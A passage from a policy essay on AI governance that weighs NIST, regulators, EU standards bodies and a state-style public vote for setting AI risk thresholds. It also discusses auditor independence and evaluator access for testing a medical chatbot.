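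NIST's neutrality is also less secure than its reputation suggests, because it depends on companies for much of its access to advanced AI. Any organisation with something to contribute can apply to join NIST's AI consortium. Members sign research agreements and are expected to provide expertise, models, data or facilities. NIST describes the consortium's purpose as finding techniques and metrics that promote the development of superintelligence. If NIST also set binding limits, companies might share less with it, or try to influence the limits through what they shared.

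Combining promotion and regulation in one agency has caused trouble before. The Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Political pressure is another problem. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. The White House has directed NIST to remove certain subjects from its risk framework, and NIST states that the consortium's activities may change with government priorities. An administration that wanted a particular company's model on or off the market would have a reason to pressure whoever set the threshold.

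Having a regulator set the threshold instead of NIST would not remove this pressure. Officials could still tell NIST not to measure a harm, and a harm that isn't measured is unlikely to get a limit. A regulator is not safe from interference either. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that two Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to remove the leaders of independent agencies. A regulator that relied on a vague duty to keep AI "safe" would therefore be in a weak position, so Congress should state clearly that the regulator may set numerical limits.

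The EU divides the work among more bodies. Its AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make sure the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable", and to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance. At the European Commission's request, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write technical standards for complying with the Act. If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The Act also directs the Commission to encourage work on benchmarks with metrology authorities, whose role is closest to NIST's.

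This arrangement separates measurement from lawmaking, but it can leave no one clearly responsible for setting the threshold. Legislators used the word "acceptable" and left the details to others. If a standards committee then specifies how to assess risk but not how much is acceptable, the company decides. The standards were also late, which was one reason the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review, those rules will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028.

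Handbook 44 seems a better model than either the EU's system or a limit chosen by NIST. NIST supplies the measurement, enforcement officials vote publicly on the tolerance, and state law makes it binding. For AI, the vote should include people who represent patients and other users, which would also make it more like the panels that experts preferred in the OECD survey. NIST should publish the consequences of any limit that a serious participant proposes, because choosing which options appear in the table influences the decision.

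### Who does the testing

Even a well-chosen limit will not protect anyone if the developer picks a lenient tester. A testing company that fails a developer's chatbot may lose that developer's next contract to another tester.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to developers. Participating developers would pay a fee to fund the audits. Auditors would have less reason to please a developer, since the developer could not choose whether to hire them again.

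The proposal starts from the complaint that AI safety claims "rely entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on testers they selected. This is slightly overstated, because NIST has published its own evaluations of models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. But DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and test. A model that its developer keeps on its own computers is harder to test, because the developer controls what the tester can see. The comparison with cars is also imperfect, because American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government tests some of the vehicles afterwards.

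The larger weakness is that the fee scheme is opt-in, so careless developers could stay out even if careful ones might join to win customers' trust. To address this, a state whose law already requires an annual audit, as Illinois's does, could also require the auditor to come from the clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would still need protection from political interference, because officials who assign auditors could send a friendly one to a favoured company. Assigning auditors at random from those with the right expertise would make that harder.

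Some key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to make the results useful. Suppose the chatbot's developer gave an evaluator a week with the product. If the evaluator had to use the developer's test cases, or saw a version that the developer later changed, the evaluator would learn little about whether patients' chatbots met the 3% limit. The evaluator would need to choose fresh cases, confirm which version was on sale and apply the published decision rule. The access agreement should also let the evaluator publish a failing result without the developer's permission.
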